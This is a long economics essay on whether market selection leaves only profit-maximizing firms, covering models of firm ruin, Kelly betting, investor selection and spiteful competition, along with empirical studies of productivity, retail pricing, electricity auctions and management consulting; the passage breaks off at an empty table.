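Even a market that settles into something like competitive equilibrium may not have selected the most efficient firms. Beker studied an industry with a single product, where firms again grow out of retained earnings. Profits fall to zero in the long run, as the standard theory predicts. Firms promote their own workers into better-paid jobs, so people will accept a lower starting wage at a firm they expect to grow. Suppose one firm needs 10 new workers and pays each 100, while another needs 11 but pays each only 85 because its workers expect promotion. The first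 firm spends 1,000 and the second spends 935. The less efficient firm has lower costs, so it grows faster, and its workers get the promotions they expected.

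## When survival and maximum profit come apart

Selection favors whatever helps a firm survive or grow. That wasn't efficiency in Beker's industry, and it may not be high expected profit either. The difference between what helps a firm survive and what maximizes its expected profit matters most when its earnings are uncertain or when it can hurt its rivals.

### Firms that run out of money

Dutta and Radner asked whether a firm that maximizes expected profit will survive if its earnings vary at random. In their model, a firm has a stock of capital, which we can think of as cash. Earnings add to this stock, and losses and payments to the owners reduce it. The firm fails when the stock runs out.

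Dutta and Radner measure profit by the payments owners receive, discounted at the rate of interest. If they had counted earnings instead, the best policy would have been never to pay the owners, since this keeps the firm going longest. They find that unacceptable, though they accept that markets would select profit maximizers if profit meant earnings.

A maximizing firm compares the value of a dollar paid out now with the value of a dollar kept as protection. When the firm is short of cash, a dollar is worth more inside it because it lowers the risk of failure. This advantage shrinks as cash builds up, until a dollar is worth the same inside the firm as outside, and the firm pays out everything above that level. Because its cash never grows beyond that level, a run of losses long enough to use it all up will eventually come. Dutta and Radner prove that the firm fails with probability one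 and that the expected time until it fails is finite.

Other firms may last forever. If a firm pays its owners at a constant rate, the probability that it never fails is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

where m is its average earnings per year, w is the amount it pays out per year, y is its starting cash and s is the variance of a year's earnings. The formula holds if m is greater than w. Otherwise the firm is certain to fail. With m = 1, w = 0.5, y = 4 and s = 4, the probability of lasting forever is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. If the firm starts with 8 instead of 4, it is about 86%. The firm keeps half of its earnings on average, so if it gets through the early years, its cash grows without limit and a run of losses becomes less and less likely to exhaust it.

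But the maximizer may not fail for a long time. Suppose it has the same earnings, also starts with 4, and the interest rate is 5% a year. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, it pays out everything above about 8.4 and lasts 110 years on average. For roughly the first forty years, it is more likely to be in business than the firm with constant payments, because it pays nothing until its cash reaches that level. If the interest rate is 10%, the maximizer keeps only about 5.7 and lasts 26 years on average. So the result matters more in practice when owners are impatient.

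Maximizers can become a shrinking share of firms even when new ones keep entering. Suppose one firm of each kind opens every year with 4 in cash, and the interest rate is 5%. The number of maximizers levels off at about 110, but firms with constant payments keep accumulating and make up about 85% of the total after a thousand years. In Dutta and Radner's general result, the maximizers' share of all firms falls to zero. That share counts all firms equally, regardless of size. Dutta and Radner mention an earlier model, by Dutta and Sundaram, in which firms that aim to survive come to dominate the population while the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth.

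### Investors, rescues and takeovers

A firm that doesn't maximize profit can still attract investors, because they compare it with their other opportunities, not with what it would be worth if it maximized profit. At an interest rate of 5%, the maximizer's future payments are worth 14.9 when it opens, and the other firm's are worth 7.3. If 4 invested elsewhere would bring payments worth 6, both firms can attract the 4 they need.

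Competition for capital removes this slack only from the least productive firms that get funded, which have to give investors everything they can. More productive firms can offer the going rate and keep what is left as cash. Dutta and Radner point out that the slack would disappear if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. If copying takes any time, some slack remains, though presumably little if copying is quick.

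Investors have good reason to rescue the maximizer when it runs out of cash, because its prospects are as good as ever. If they put in another 8.4, they would own a firm worth 20, a gain of 11.6, so they should rescue it unless the rescue itself costs more than 11.6, which is over eleven years of average earnings. Dutta and Radner reply that each rescue may cost more than the last, because of legal fees and worse terms, so that investors eventually give up. They also suggest that investors who can't observe a manager's decisions may want to commit to replacing managers after a certain amount of losses. Both explanations are possible, but they make the result depend on rescues being very expensive or on investors distrusting managers.

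Takeovers threaten firms that pay out too little. Suppose the firm with constant payments has built up 30 in cash. It pays its owners 0.5 a year, a stream worth at most 10 to them. A buyer could pay out 21.6 at once and run the rest as a maximizing firm worth 20. The buyer would gain more than 31 before takeover costs, and the gain grows with the firm's cash. Dutta and Radner think that these costs, including the loss of the current managers' knowledge, would let some firms hold more cash than a maximizer would. That seems right for moderate amounts, but a firm with very large cash holdings would probably avoid a takeover only if its owner refused to sell.

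The result also depends on returns to scale. Dutta and Radner assume that extra capital in a firm earns less than the market rate of interest. If it earned the market rate, keeping cash would cost the owners nothing, and a profit maximizer would have no reason to limit how much it kept. With constant returns, as in Blume and Easley's model of retained earnings, maximum profit would be either zero or infinite, according to Dutta and Radner, so there would be no best policy to compare with the others.

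Friedman could accept most of this. In the example, the two firms have the same earnings and differ only in how much cash they keep, so an economist who wants to predict prices may not care which kind survives. In the general model, firms also choose how much risk to take, so their production can differ. A maximizer that is nearly out of cash takes as little risk as a firm that cares only about survival, but once its cash reaches its limit, it chooses the highest average earnings, however risky.

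Firms don't have to give up much profit to have some chance of lasting forever. In one of Dutta and Radner's examples, the entrepreneur pays investors what the market requires but leaves her own share in the firm. Even if her share is only 1% of the payments, the firm can still have some chance of never failing. This firm fits Friedman's claim, which was only that survivors approximately maximize returns. But selection in the model favors firms with a low risk of ever running out of cash, and these can be very close to maximizing profit or far from it.

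### Bets that compound

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler can bet on heads at even money, so that a winning bet earns as much as the stake. Betting everything he has each time maximizes his expected wealth, which grows by 20% per bet and reaches 6.2 times his starting money after ten bets. But this average comes from a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times his starting money and a 99.4% chance of having nothing.

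If he stakes a fixed share f instead, each win multiplies his money by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. When 60% of his bets win, as they will over a long period, his money grows on average by a factor of

(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

per bet.

| Share staked | Growth of expected wealth per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin |

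Long-run growth is highest at 20%. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proved that a gambler who stakes the growth-maximizing share will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead. The result depends on reinvestment. Kelly also imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should choose the bet with the highest expected value, and he will eventually get ahead of everyone who chooses differently. A firm that grows by reinvesting its profits is more like the first gambler.

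Average and typical results can differ enormously. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, considered even-money bets on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They calculated that someone who starts with $25 and stakes 20% on heads in each of 300 flips has an expected final wealth of about $3.2 million, but a median of about $10,500. They also gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on such a coin. The participants knew the odds, but 28% of them went bust, and 18 people staked everything on a single flip. Winnings were capped at $250, so staking exactly 20% wasn't necessarily best, but Haghani and Dewey calculated that anyone who consistently staked between 10% and 20% had a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Only 21% of the participants reached it. People evidently bet in very different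 ways, and selection can act on those differences.

These results also affect Friedman's claim about "expected returns", a term he let include expected utility. The gambler who stakes 20% maximizes the expected logarithm of his wealth, which is one kind of expected utility. Someone who dislikes risk more may rationally stake 10%. Selection favors the one whose tastes happen to produce the fastest growth, so if both start with the same amount, the gambler staking 20% will typically have 90% of their combined wealth after about 430 bets.

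High expected returns are therefore a poor predictor of survival. A gambler who stakes 40% has twice the expected return of one who stakes 20%, but his money slowly shrinks. Blume and Easley (2008) make a similar point in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* about a well-known model in which misinformed investors earn higher expected returns than rational ones by taking extra risk. We can't tell from these higher returns whether the misinformed investors would survive.

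### Which investors markets select

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on what everyone else buys. Suppose investors can buy one asset that pays 1 if the coin lands heads and another that pays 1 if it lands tails. If many of them want the heads asset, its price goes up and it becomes a worse bet.

In 1992, Blume and Easley showed that such a market selects investors by how fast their share of total wealth is expected to grow. If one investor has the best rule by this measure, she ends up with all the wealth, and prices come to reflect her beliefs. The best rule is to save at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else and to divide the savings according to the true probabilities. In the coin example, she puts 60% into heads and 40% into tails, whatever they cost. If each asset costs 0.50, her savings are multiplied by 1.2 after heads and by 0.8 after tails,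 as if she had staked 20% of them on heads at even money.

In this model, a rational investor can lose out to one with less accurate beliefs. Suppose one investor knows that the chance of heads is 60%, but dislikes risk so much that she always puts 52% of her savings into heads and 48% into tails. Another wrongly believes that the chance is 62%, and puts 62% of his savings into heads and 38% into tails. If they save equal shares of their wealth and start with the same amount, he will typically have 90% of their combined wealth after about 180 tosses, because his portfolio is closer to the one that grows fastest.

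Accurate beliefs do better when investors plan both their saving and their portfolios to maximize expected utility. Blume and Easley showed in 2006 that the survival of such investors in complete markets depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. Alvaro Sandroni had reached a similar conclusion in 2000.

To see why, take again an investor who knows the coin's true odds, A, and one who thinks it is fair, B. An investor's marginal utility is the value to her of consuming a little more. When A and B have made all the trades they want, the following holds after every sequence of tosses:

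B's marginal utility / A's marginal utility = constant × (probability A gave the sequence / probability B gave the sequence)

After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the probability A gave to the sequence is more than 500 million times the probability B gave to it. B thought this sequence was very unlikely, so he was willing to sell claims on it cheaply. A's marginal utility can't fall below a certain level, because the economy has only so much for her to consume. B's marginal utility must therefore be enormous, which means he has almost nothing left to consume. His attitude to risk affects only how quickly this happens.

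Patience can outweigh accuracy, though. Suppose A's discount factor is 0.95, B's is 0.98, and both have logarithmic utility. In the long run, A's better forecasts raise her consumption relative to B's by about 2% per toss, but her impatience lowers it by about 3%, so only B survives.

Investors who start out uncertain can also survive if they learn. According to Blume and Easley, the market favors investors who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and don't rule out the truth at the start. It also favors those with fewer unknowns to estimate. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to one theorem in Blume and Easley's 2006 paper. The theorem gave a condition meant to guarantee that an investor's share of wealth falls to zero when investors differ in patience and may learn. The argument about A and B doesn't depend on that theorem.

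There may also be no fixed truth for investors to learn. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, considers an economy where beliefs affect what happens, as expectations of inflation affect inflation. In one example, one investor believes event 0 has a 60% chance of occurring each period, and another believes the same of event 1. The actual odds favor the event considered more likely by the investor with the larger share of consumption, so whoever gets ahead early tends to become right. The market still selects accurate beliefs, but which beliefs are accurate depends partly on early luck.

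Stable and accurate beliefs matter for a firm's survival only if a competitor has them. Leoni (2008), in *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*, studied a monopolist who buys contracts to protect itself against changes in costs and demand. With mistaken beliefs, the monopolist earns less than it could but normally keeps making a profit, like the town monopolist who charged 6. If a competitor with accurate beliefs enters, the monopolist's profit falls toward zero unless it improves its own beliefs.

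### Hurting a rival more than oneself

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, pointed out that a firm with market power can choose to give up some profit in a way that reduces its rivals' profits by more. He called this "spiteful" behavior. It makes the firm less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its rivals.

Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing its own output. The table shows what happens if firm A produces more anyway.

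| A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

If A produces 5, it gives up 1 in profit but reduces B's profit by 4. A's profit lead over B is largest at an output of 6, where A earns a quarter less than it could. If B also produces 6, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything. Either firm could then earn 9 by cutting its output to 3, but its rival would earn 18, so a firm that cares only about its lead will stay at 6.

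Whether this helps A survive depends on how the market removes firms. Alchian noted that success is relative to actual competitors, but his test was whether profit is positive, and both firms in the table pass it. Spite helps A survive if owners reinvest their profits, so that the more profitable firm gains share, or if investors fund whichever firm is doing better. It can also help if firms have overheads. Suppose each firm pays 13 a year whatever it produces. When both produce 4, each makes a profit of 3. If A produces 5, it makes 2 while B loses 1 and eventually closes, after which A can earn 23 a year as a monopolist. In that case, though, a far-sighted maximizer might do the same on purpose, and A's behavior looks irrational only if one counts a single year.

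The effect also shrinks as the number of firms grows. When each of n firms in this market produces 12/(n + 1), none can earn more by changing its own output. When each produces 12/n, none can gain a lead over the others by doing so. These outputs are 4 and 6 for two firms, but 1 and about 1.09 for eleven.

### Copying the most profitable firm

Firms can end up at the spiteful output without wanting to hurt anybody. In *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, a 1996 working paper published as an article in 1997, Vega Redondo studied firms that usually copy whatever has been successful and occasionally try something else. Suppose both firms produce 4, and one tries 5. The firm producing 5 earns 15 and the other earns 12, so both produce 5 next time and earn 10 each. If one then tries 6, it earns 6 and the other earns 5, so both switch to 6 and earn nothing. If one goes back to 5, it earns 5 while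 the other earns 6, so the other doesn't copy it.

All the firms sell at the same price, so when it exceeds the cost of making another unit, the firm that sells most earns most, and the others copy it. When the price is below that cost, the firm that sells least loses least. Vega-Redondo proved that if firms rarely experiment, they end up at the output where price equals marginal cost. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other situations, including the use of a shared resource.

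In this example, an economist can predict the price correctly by treating firms as if they maximize profit, as Friedman proposed, even though neither firm comes close to doing so. Each could earn 9 by cutting its output. The price is zero, as the standard model of perfect competition predicts, despite there being only two firms. The economist must, however, also assume that firms take the price as given. If she made the more realistic assumption that they know their output affects the price, she would wrongly predict a price of 4.

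Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) showed in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that, in theory, a slight difference in fixed costs can undo Vega Redondo's result. Suppose firm A's fixed costs are 2 lower than firm B's, and both firms produce 6 units. If A cuts its output to 5, it earns 7, including its cost advantage, while B earns 6. B then copies A, not realizing that A's higher profit comes from its lower costs. With such a cost difference, the industry may spend some of its time at any output level, with all firms producing the same amount.

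People seem less sensitive to differences between firms than the theory suggests. Apesteguia and colleagues put 45 students into three-firm markets for 60 rounds. The students didn't know how the market worked, but saw one another's choices and earnings. At the equilibrium output of 30 each, no firm could earn more by changing its output alone. The competitive output was 40 each, which was also the maximum allowed. Average output was 34.1 when the firms were identical and 34.7 when one of them received a fixed bonus. Profits were about 40% below the equilibrium level in both cases.

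Longer experiments ended differently. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2013), Daniel Friedman (not Milton), Huck and colleagues ran markets of two or three firms for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. Output was very competitive for the first 50 periods, but then it began to fall. It dropped below the equilibrium level and, in markets with two firms, almost reached the level that maximizes the firms' joint profit. The participants seem to have stopped copying the most profitable firm and started matching one another's output, which made it pointless to produce more than the others.

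People who see that a habit makes them poor may drop it, which limits what imitation can explain. But players in the experiment stayed in the market however little they earned. Two firms that restrict output to 3 each earn 18, and a newcomer that produced more would earn more than either of them. If markets removed the less profitable firms, cooperation might not last.

Spite stops working when each firm is too small to affect its rivals. Luo's *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (2009) models an industry that new firms keep entering. Each firm picks an output at random, never changes it, and leaves when its accumulated profit becomes negative. As firms become tiny relative to the market and entry costs become small, the only long-run survivors are firms that have the best technology and market conditions and that happen to produce their profit-maximizing output.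 This result is close to Friedman's claim, but it holds in an industry where no firm can gain by hurting another and none has to keep cash against random losses like those in Dutta and Radner's model.

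## What studies of real firms show about selection and profit

Measuring how strongly selection acts on real firms requires data, because models can only predict its effects on an industry under given conditions. Some researchers have followed thousands of firms to see whether the better ones grow and the worse ones close, which tests the premises of Friedman's argument. Others have compared firms' decisions with the decisions that would have been most profitable, which tests his conclusion that surviving firms act as if they maximize returns.

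### Gaps between rivals

Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency. If markets removed inefficient firms quickly, those that remained should be about equally efficient. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen report calculations by the economist Chad Syverson for narrowly defined US manufacturing industries. In the average industry, a plant at the 90th percentile has four times the labor productivity of a plant at the 10th. Better machinery could explain some of that gap, but total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs together, still differs by a factor of almost two.

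The presence of unproductive firms doesn't prove that selection is weak, because such firms may close all the time while new ones replace them, as in Winter's argument about entry. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, cite evidence that about half of new firms close within five years. An unproductive firm may also be maximizing profit, if its owner has an old mill and is earning as much from it as possible. To measure selection, researchers have to find out which firms close and which grow.

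### Which firms close

Most data sets record a firm's revenue but not its prices, so they can make an inefficient firm look productive. Suppose two bakeries each spend 450 a day on the same inputs. One bakes 100 loaves and sells them for 5 each. The other bakes only 80 but sells them for 7 each, because it is next to a train station. The second bakery takes in 560 and the first 500, so a researcher who sees only revenue will wrongly rank the second as more efficient.

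In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied US industries for which they had both quantities and prices, so they could separate physical efficiency from price. They found that physically efficient producers tend to charge lower prices, so revenue figures hide part of their advantage. Efficiency and strong demand both help a producer survive, but earlier studies had mixed the two and understated the effect of each.

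This supports Friedman's premise that firms lose resources if they do badly, and suggests that selection is stronger than it had seemed. But markets select for profit, and the bakery by the station can stay profitable even if it never becomes efficient.

Evidence on young firms is harder to reconcile with either Friedman's argument or Alchian's. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed a representative cohort of new US firms. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but profitability had no significant effect on survival and played a negligible role in growth. Together, productivity and profitability explained only a modest part of the variation in exit rates. Selection on growth was stronger in services, low-tech industries and less concentrated industries.

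Alchian's criterion for survival was realized positive profit, so profitability should have affected which firms survived. Perhaps the firms were too young for this effect to appear. Investors may fund a new firm through years of losses if they expect it to do well later, and an owner may close a profitable shop to take a better job. Alchian's criterion could still hold over a longer period, once the investors' money has run out.

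### Whether better firms grow

Selection can also work without any firm closing, if better firms grow faster. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues tested this in *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), using data from about 1990 to 2004 on Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees. They divided the process into two steps: productive firms should earn higher profits, and profitable firms should then expand.

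Productivity was strongly linked to profitability, but profitability accounted for only about 5% of the variation in growth rates in most industries. Productivity typically accounted for less than 5%, and most often less than 3%. Bottazzi and colleagues also report that a 2007 study by Alex Coad found no robust association between profitability and later growth.

Heredity does not seem to be the missing condition here. Bottazzi and colleagues measured how much of a firm's position carried over from one year to the next, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The average for productivity was about 1 in both Italy and France. For profitability it was 0.94 in Italy and 0.97 in France, and for growth it was below 0.2. Productive and profitable firms tended to stay that way but not to keep growing, which fits Winter's doubt about whether profitable firms expand.

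A small yearly effect could still matter if it accumulates. Suppose growth rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and productivity accounts for 3% of their variance. A firm one standard deviation above average in productivity then grows about 3.5 points faster each year, since 20 × √0.03 ≈ 3.5. If it keeps that lead, in about 20 years it will have doubled in size relative to the average firm. Luck would cause most of the variation in any one year, but it tends to average out over time.

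If that were happening, productivity and growth should be more clearly linked over longer periods. Bottazzi and colleagues repeated their analysis with averages over four or five years, and in about half of the industries they could no longer distinguish the effect of productivity from zero. But their method compares each firm with itself at other times, so a firm that was always more productive than its rivals and always grew faster would add nothing to the measured effect, even though selection should favor such a firm.

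Dosi, Moschella and colleagues applied a method that counts such lasting differences to 36,144 manufacturers in four countries from 2000 to 2007. They also measured how much of each industry's productivity growth came from workers moving to more productive firms. Suppose two firms employ equal numbers of workers, who produce 10 each in one firm and 20 each in the other, so the industry's average is 15. The average rises to 16 if the more productive firm's share of workers grows to 60%, or if every worker produces 1 more. Only the shift of workers is a sign of selection.

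| Country | Firms | Share of productivity growth from workers changing firms | Share of variation in sales growth explained by productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

The percentages are medians across industries. By either measure, selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, which are usually considered more market-oriented, than in France. There was little pattern by industry either. In textiles, movement between firms accounted for 57% of productivity growth in France, but its contribution was negative in the other three countries.

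Productivity explained more of the variation in growth here than in the earlier study, but almost all of its effect came from changes in a firm's own productivity. Firms grew when they became more productive, but those that were consistently more productive than their rivals didn't grow noticeably faster.

A defender of the selection argument could say that this is what to expect if firms have already reached the right size. A bakery that learns to bake more cheaply will cut its price, win some customers and then stop growing, because the remaining customers live too far away. This interpretation is reasonable, and it would mean that markets do reward efficiency. But the worse bakeries would keep their nearby customers and stay in business, so it doesn't support the claim that markets remove them.

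Dosi and colleagues could not tell firms that had closed from firms with missing records, so they measured selection only among continuing firms. They found that selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms than among large ones.

### One price for every store

Even if selection is weak, firms might still maximize profit because their managers do so deliberately. Testing Friedman's conclusion requires knowing which decision would have been most profitable.

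Many supermarket chains seem to forgo profit by charging nearly the same prices in neighborhoods with very different incomes. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) cite two studies published that year that found this pricing pattern. In one, *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gives up about $16 million of profit a year by pricing this way. Differences in average prices between chains, however, were broadly consistent with profit maximization. An economist could therefore use the maximization hypothesis to compare prices between chains, but it would mislead her about price differences between stores in the same chain.

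To see what uniform pricing costs a chain, suppose it has two stores, its product costs 4 a unit, and each store would sell 100 units at a price of 6. The elasticity of demand is 3 in one store and 2 in the other, so the most profitable prices are 6 and 8, which together earn a profit of 425. The best single price is about 6.70, which earns 410.

The usual defense of uniform pricing is that the researchers have overlooked some drawbacks of local pricing. Setting prices store by store takes staff and software, customers may resent paying more than people in the next town, and a chain may not be able to measure price sensitivity accurately in each store. Rivals may also respond. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) describes a Columbia Business School study of 11 million observations of digital camera sales in 1,600 local markets. Its researchers compared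 two retailers that set national prices with a third that set local ones, and found that national pricing can be more profitable for large chains, depending on the competition. One possible reason is that a chain committed to a national price can't easily cut it to fight a rival in one town, which makes local price wars less likely.

### When hidden costs make the hypothesis untestable

Any of these explanations might be right, but an economist can reconcile any behavior with profit maximization by appealing to unmeasured costs. Suppose an economist knows that the town monopolist faces a price of 10 minus the quantity she sells, but doesn't know her costs. If the monopolist charges 7, the economist can infer that each unit costs her 4, because 7 would then be the most profitable price. If she charges 5.50, the economist can infer a cost of 1. Every price from 5 to 10 is the most profitable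 one for some cost between 0 and 10, so no price in that range could count as evidence against maximization.

Hortaçsu and colleagues point out that many studies of pricing assume that firms maximize expected profit and use the firms' prices to calculate their costs. This can be a sensible way to estimate costs, but it can't test the assumption. A defender of the assumption who says that local pricing must cost the median chain at least $16 million a year, because otherwise the chain would do it, isn't testing it either.

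The hypothesis becomes testable again if researchers can measure the cost separately, or if the supposed cost has other consequences they can check. If chains avoid local pricing because of a fixed cost for staff and software, the chains that would gain most from it should be the first to adopt it. If they are no more likely to adopt it than others, a fixed cost is probably not the reason.

### Bidding in the Texas electricity market

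Hortaçsu and colleagues chose the electricity industry because they could measure its costs. Texas opened a wholesale power market in 2001. Power companies sell most of their output by contract and schedule production a day ahead, but demand may differ from what they scheduled, for instance on an unexpectedly hot afternoon. An hourly auction covers the gap. Each company offers extra power at a range of prices, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, then pays all the winners the same price.

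The researchers studied 99 auctions held at 6 pm on weekdays between August 2002 and January 2003. They calculated what extra power would cost each company from fuel prices and the technical records of each power plant. They also had every bid, so they could subtract rivals' offers from total demand to find how much a company could have sold at each price. They then applied the marginal rule to find the company's most profitable bid.

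In one auction, a large company's bids came very close to the best ones. But only Reliant, one of the two largest companies, earned more than half of the extra profit it could have made by bidding in the auctions rather than simply meeting its contracts. Depending on the company, the best bids would have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than staying out, which seems enough to pay for a few good traders.

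The smaller companies mostly asked too high a price and offered too little power. In one auction, a company with nearly 400 megawatts available offered only 35. In an invented example, power costs a company 20 per megawatt-hour, and the price is 30 minus one fortieth of the megawatts it sells. The company earns the most, 1,000 an hour, by selling 200 megawatts at a price of 25. If it sells only 35, the price rises to about 29, but its profit falls to about 320 an hour.

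Hidden costs don't explain these bids well. An error in the estimated level of costs would make a company's bids all look too high or all look too low, but the companies' bids typically rose too steeply with quantity. A cost of changing output at short notice should make companies ask more even for small increases, yet one medium-sized company asked too little for these. Companies with similar equipment also bid very differently. An earlier study of the same market, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008), also ruled out technical constraints and collusion as explanations for the small companies' bids.

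Hortaçsu and colleagues also compared the standard theory with an alternative, as Friedman thought critics should. In their model, the least sophisticated companies ignore their rivals' strategies, companies at the next level assume that all their rivals are of that kind, and companies at each higher level assume a mixture of the levels below them. They estimated the model without data from a two-month outage at a nuclear plant, then used it to predict profits during the outage. It predicted them better than a model in which every company makes its most profitable bid.

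Larger companies were more sophisticated, and managers' education also made some difference, so selection in this market is unlikely to explain the good bidding. The market was only a year old when the sample began, and only one of the companies studied had been sold by 2005. Reliant's success probably owes more to skilled people with a lot of money at stake. Friedman's "as if" can therefore be a fair description of a company even where his explanation is wrong.

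Poor bidders might have improved or disappeared later. The 2008 study found that small companies moved somewhat closer to the best bids over time, but the 2019 study found no substantial learning. In other markets, selection does seem to act on this kind of skill. Hortaçsu and colleagues cite a study by Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao of US local telephone service after it opened to competition, in which more sophisticated firms were more likely to survive.

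### Free advice for Indian textile plants

Experiments can also get around the problem of hidden costs. If researchers change how randomly chosen firms operate and those firms' profits rise, the firms had probably been missing a chance to earn more.

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India and compared them with a control group. The experiment covered 28 plants in 17 firms that wove cotton cloth, with an average of 270 employees, according to a World Bank brief by Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues. The plants that adopted the recommended practices became 17% more productive in the first year by improving quality and efficiency and reducing inventories. Within three years, the advice had led firms to open more plants.

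The Innovation Growth Lab puts the gain in annual profit at about $325,000. The consulting would have cost firms around $250,000 at market rates, so on these figures it would have paid for itself in about nine months. With only 17 firms the estimates are imprecise, but the estimated gain is large.

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted the practices mainly because they lacked information. Defending the hypothesis by saying that the firms were maximizing profit given what they knew would make it untestable again, because one could attribute any mistake to something the manager didn't know. Friedman can't use this defense in any case, since his as-if maximizer is well informed.

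Competition had not forced out the badly run firms in the experiment, apparently because better firms could not expand far enough to take their customers. Directors only had time to manage so much. Worse firms face little pressure when better firms can't grow, so the weak link between profit and growth in Europe might help explain why inefficient firms survive there too.

In *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the experiment. The original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, or about 7% a year at a steady rate. Two of the most common reasons were that managers left and directors lacked time. The original plants were still clearly better managed than the control plants.

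The practices spread widely to other plants of the same firms. Other firms rarely imitated them, perhaps because they could see the cloth but not how the plants were run. These results are direct evidence on Winter's question about heredity. Good practices can outlast the people who introduced them, but a firm can also lose them when a manager leaves.

### Mistakes too small to remove

One can also defend Friedman by accepting that firms make mistakes but arguing that only small mistakes survive. The chain with two stores earns 410 when it could earn 425, a loss of about 3.4%. If a rival of the same size sets the best price in each store and earns 10% a year, and both reinvest everything, the rival will need about 700 years to own 90% of their combined capital. Selection this slow hardly matters, but a firm within 4% of the highest possible profit arguably approximately maximizes its returns.

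This defense works better for the Texas evidence than for the Indian evidence. The Texas auctions handled only 2% to 5% of the power sold, so a company could bid badly in them and still do well overall. The Indian firms survived even though their mistakes affected their whole business.

The defense also has a problem in cases where it does apply. The chain's single price of 6.70 is 12% too high in one store and 16% too low in the other, yet it costs the chain only 3.4% of its profit. Profit changes very little with price near the best price, so selection for profit puts almost no pressure on a firm to get its prices right. Friedman wanted to use the maximization hypothesis to predict prices, but a firm's prices can be well above or below the profit-maximizing level even when its profit is close to the maximum.

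## Whether selected behavior amounts to pursuing a goal

Even if market selection left only firms that earn close to the maximum profit, it wouldn't follow that those firms pursue profit. Friedman used "as if" for both leaves, which have no goals, and a billiard player, who wants to win. Whether a surviving firm is more like the leaves or the player depends on what "as if it maximizes" describes.

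### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase can describe an industry, a firm's behavior or what goes on inside the firm:

- **The population claim:** taken together, firms' prices, output and hiring change as they would if every firm maximized profit.
- **The behavior claim:** a particular firm makes the choices that a maximizer in its position would make.
- **The process claim:** somebody in the firm has profit in mind and chooses actions because they lead to it, which is internal striving.

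In Alchian's wage example, the population claim holds without the behavior claim. The industry shifts from labor to machines, as profit-maximizing firms might have done, but only because labor-heavy firms close.

The behavior claim can likewise hold without the process claim. Winter's firm with a fixed markup can charge the most profitable price even if nobody there knows how sensitive its customers are to price. The process claim can also hold alone, if a manager wants the highest profit but misjudges demand and sets the wrong price.

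A correct prediction about a whole market, such as how a tax affects the price of cigarettes, directly supports only the population claim. The other two claims need evidence about individual firms.

### Changing the conditions

All three claims may fit the facts equally well while conditions stay the same. One can distinguish them by blocking the usual way of reaching a result and then tracking each firm. A firm that finds a new route to the same result behaves as though it has a goal. If every firm carries on as before, and the total recovers only because some close and others grow, the population has adjusted without any firm changing its behavior.

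The psychologist William James used a similar test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move toward a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he finds another way to reach her.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees does better than the filings. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and the room stays near 20. But the thermostat can only switch the heater on and off, so if the heater breaks, the room gets cold. If a lamp warms the thermostat's sensor by 5 degrees, the room settles at 15, because the thermostat controls its sensor's temperature, not the room's.

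Suppose a busy road has 100 bakeries, of which 90 sell only over the counter and 10 also deliver, and the council closes the road. If every bakery follows a fixed rule for how it sells, the 90 gradually close while the other 10 expand. If the owners plan, the 90 buy vans and start delivering. Every surviving bakery eventually delivers in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from industry totals which happened and has to follow individual bakeries.

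| | After a familiar disturbance | After a new obstacle | When someone announces the obstacle in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
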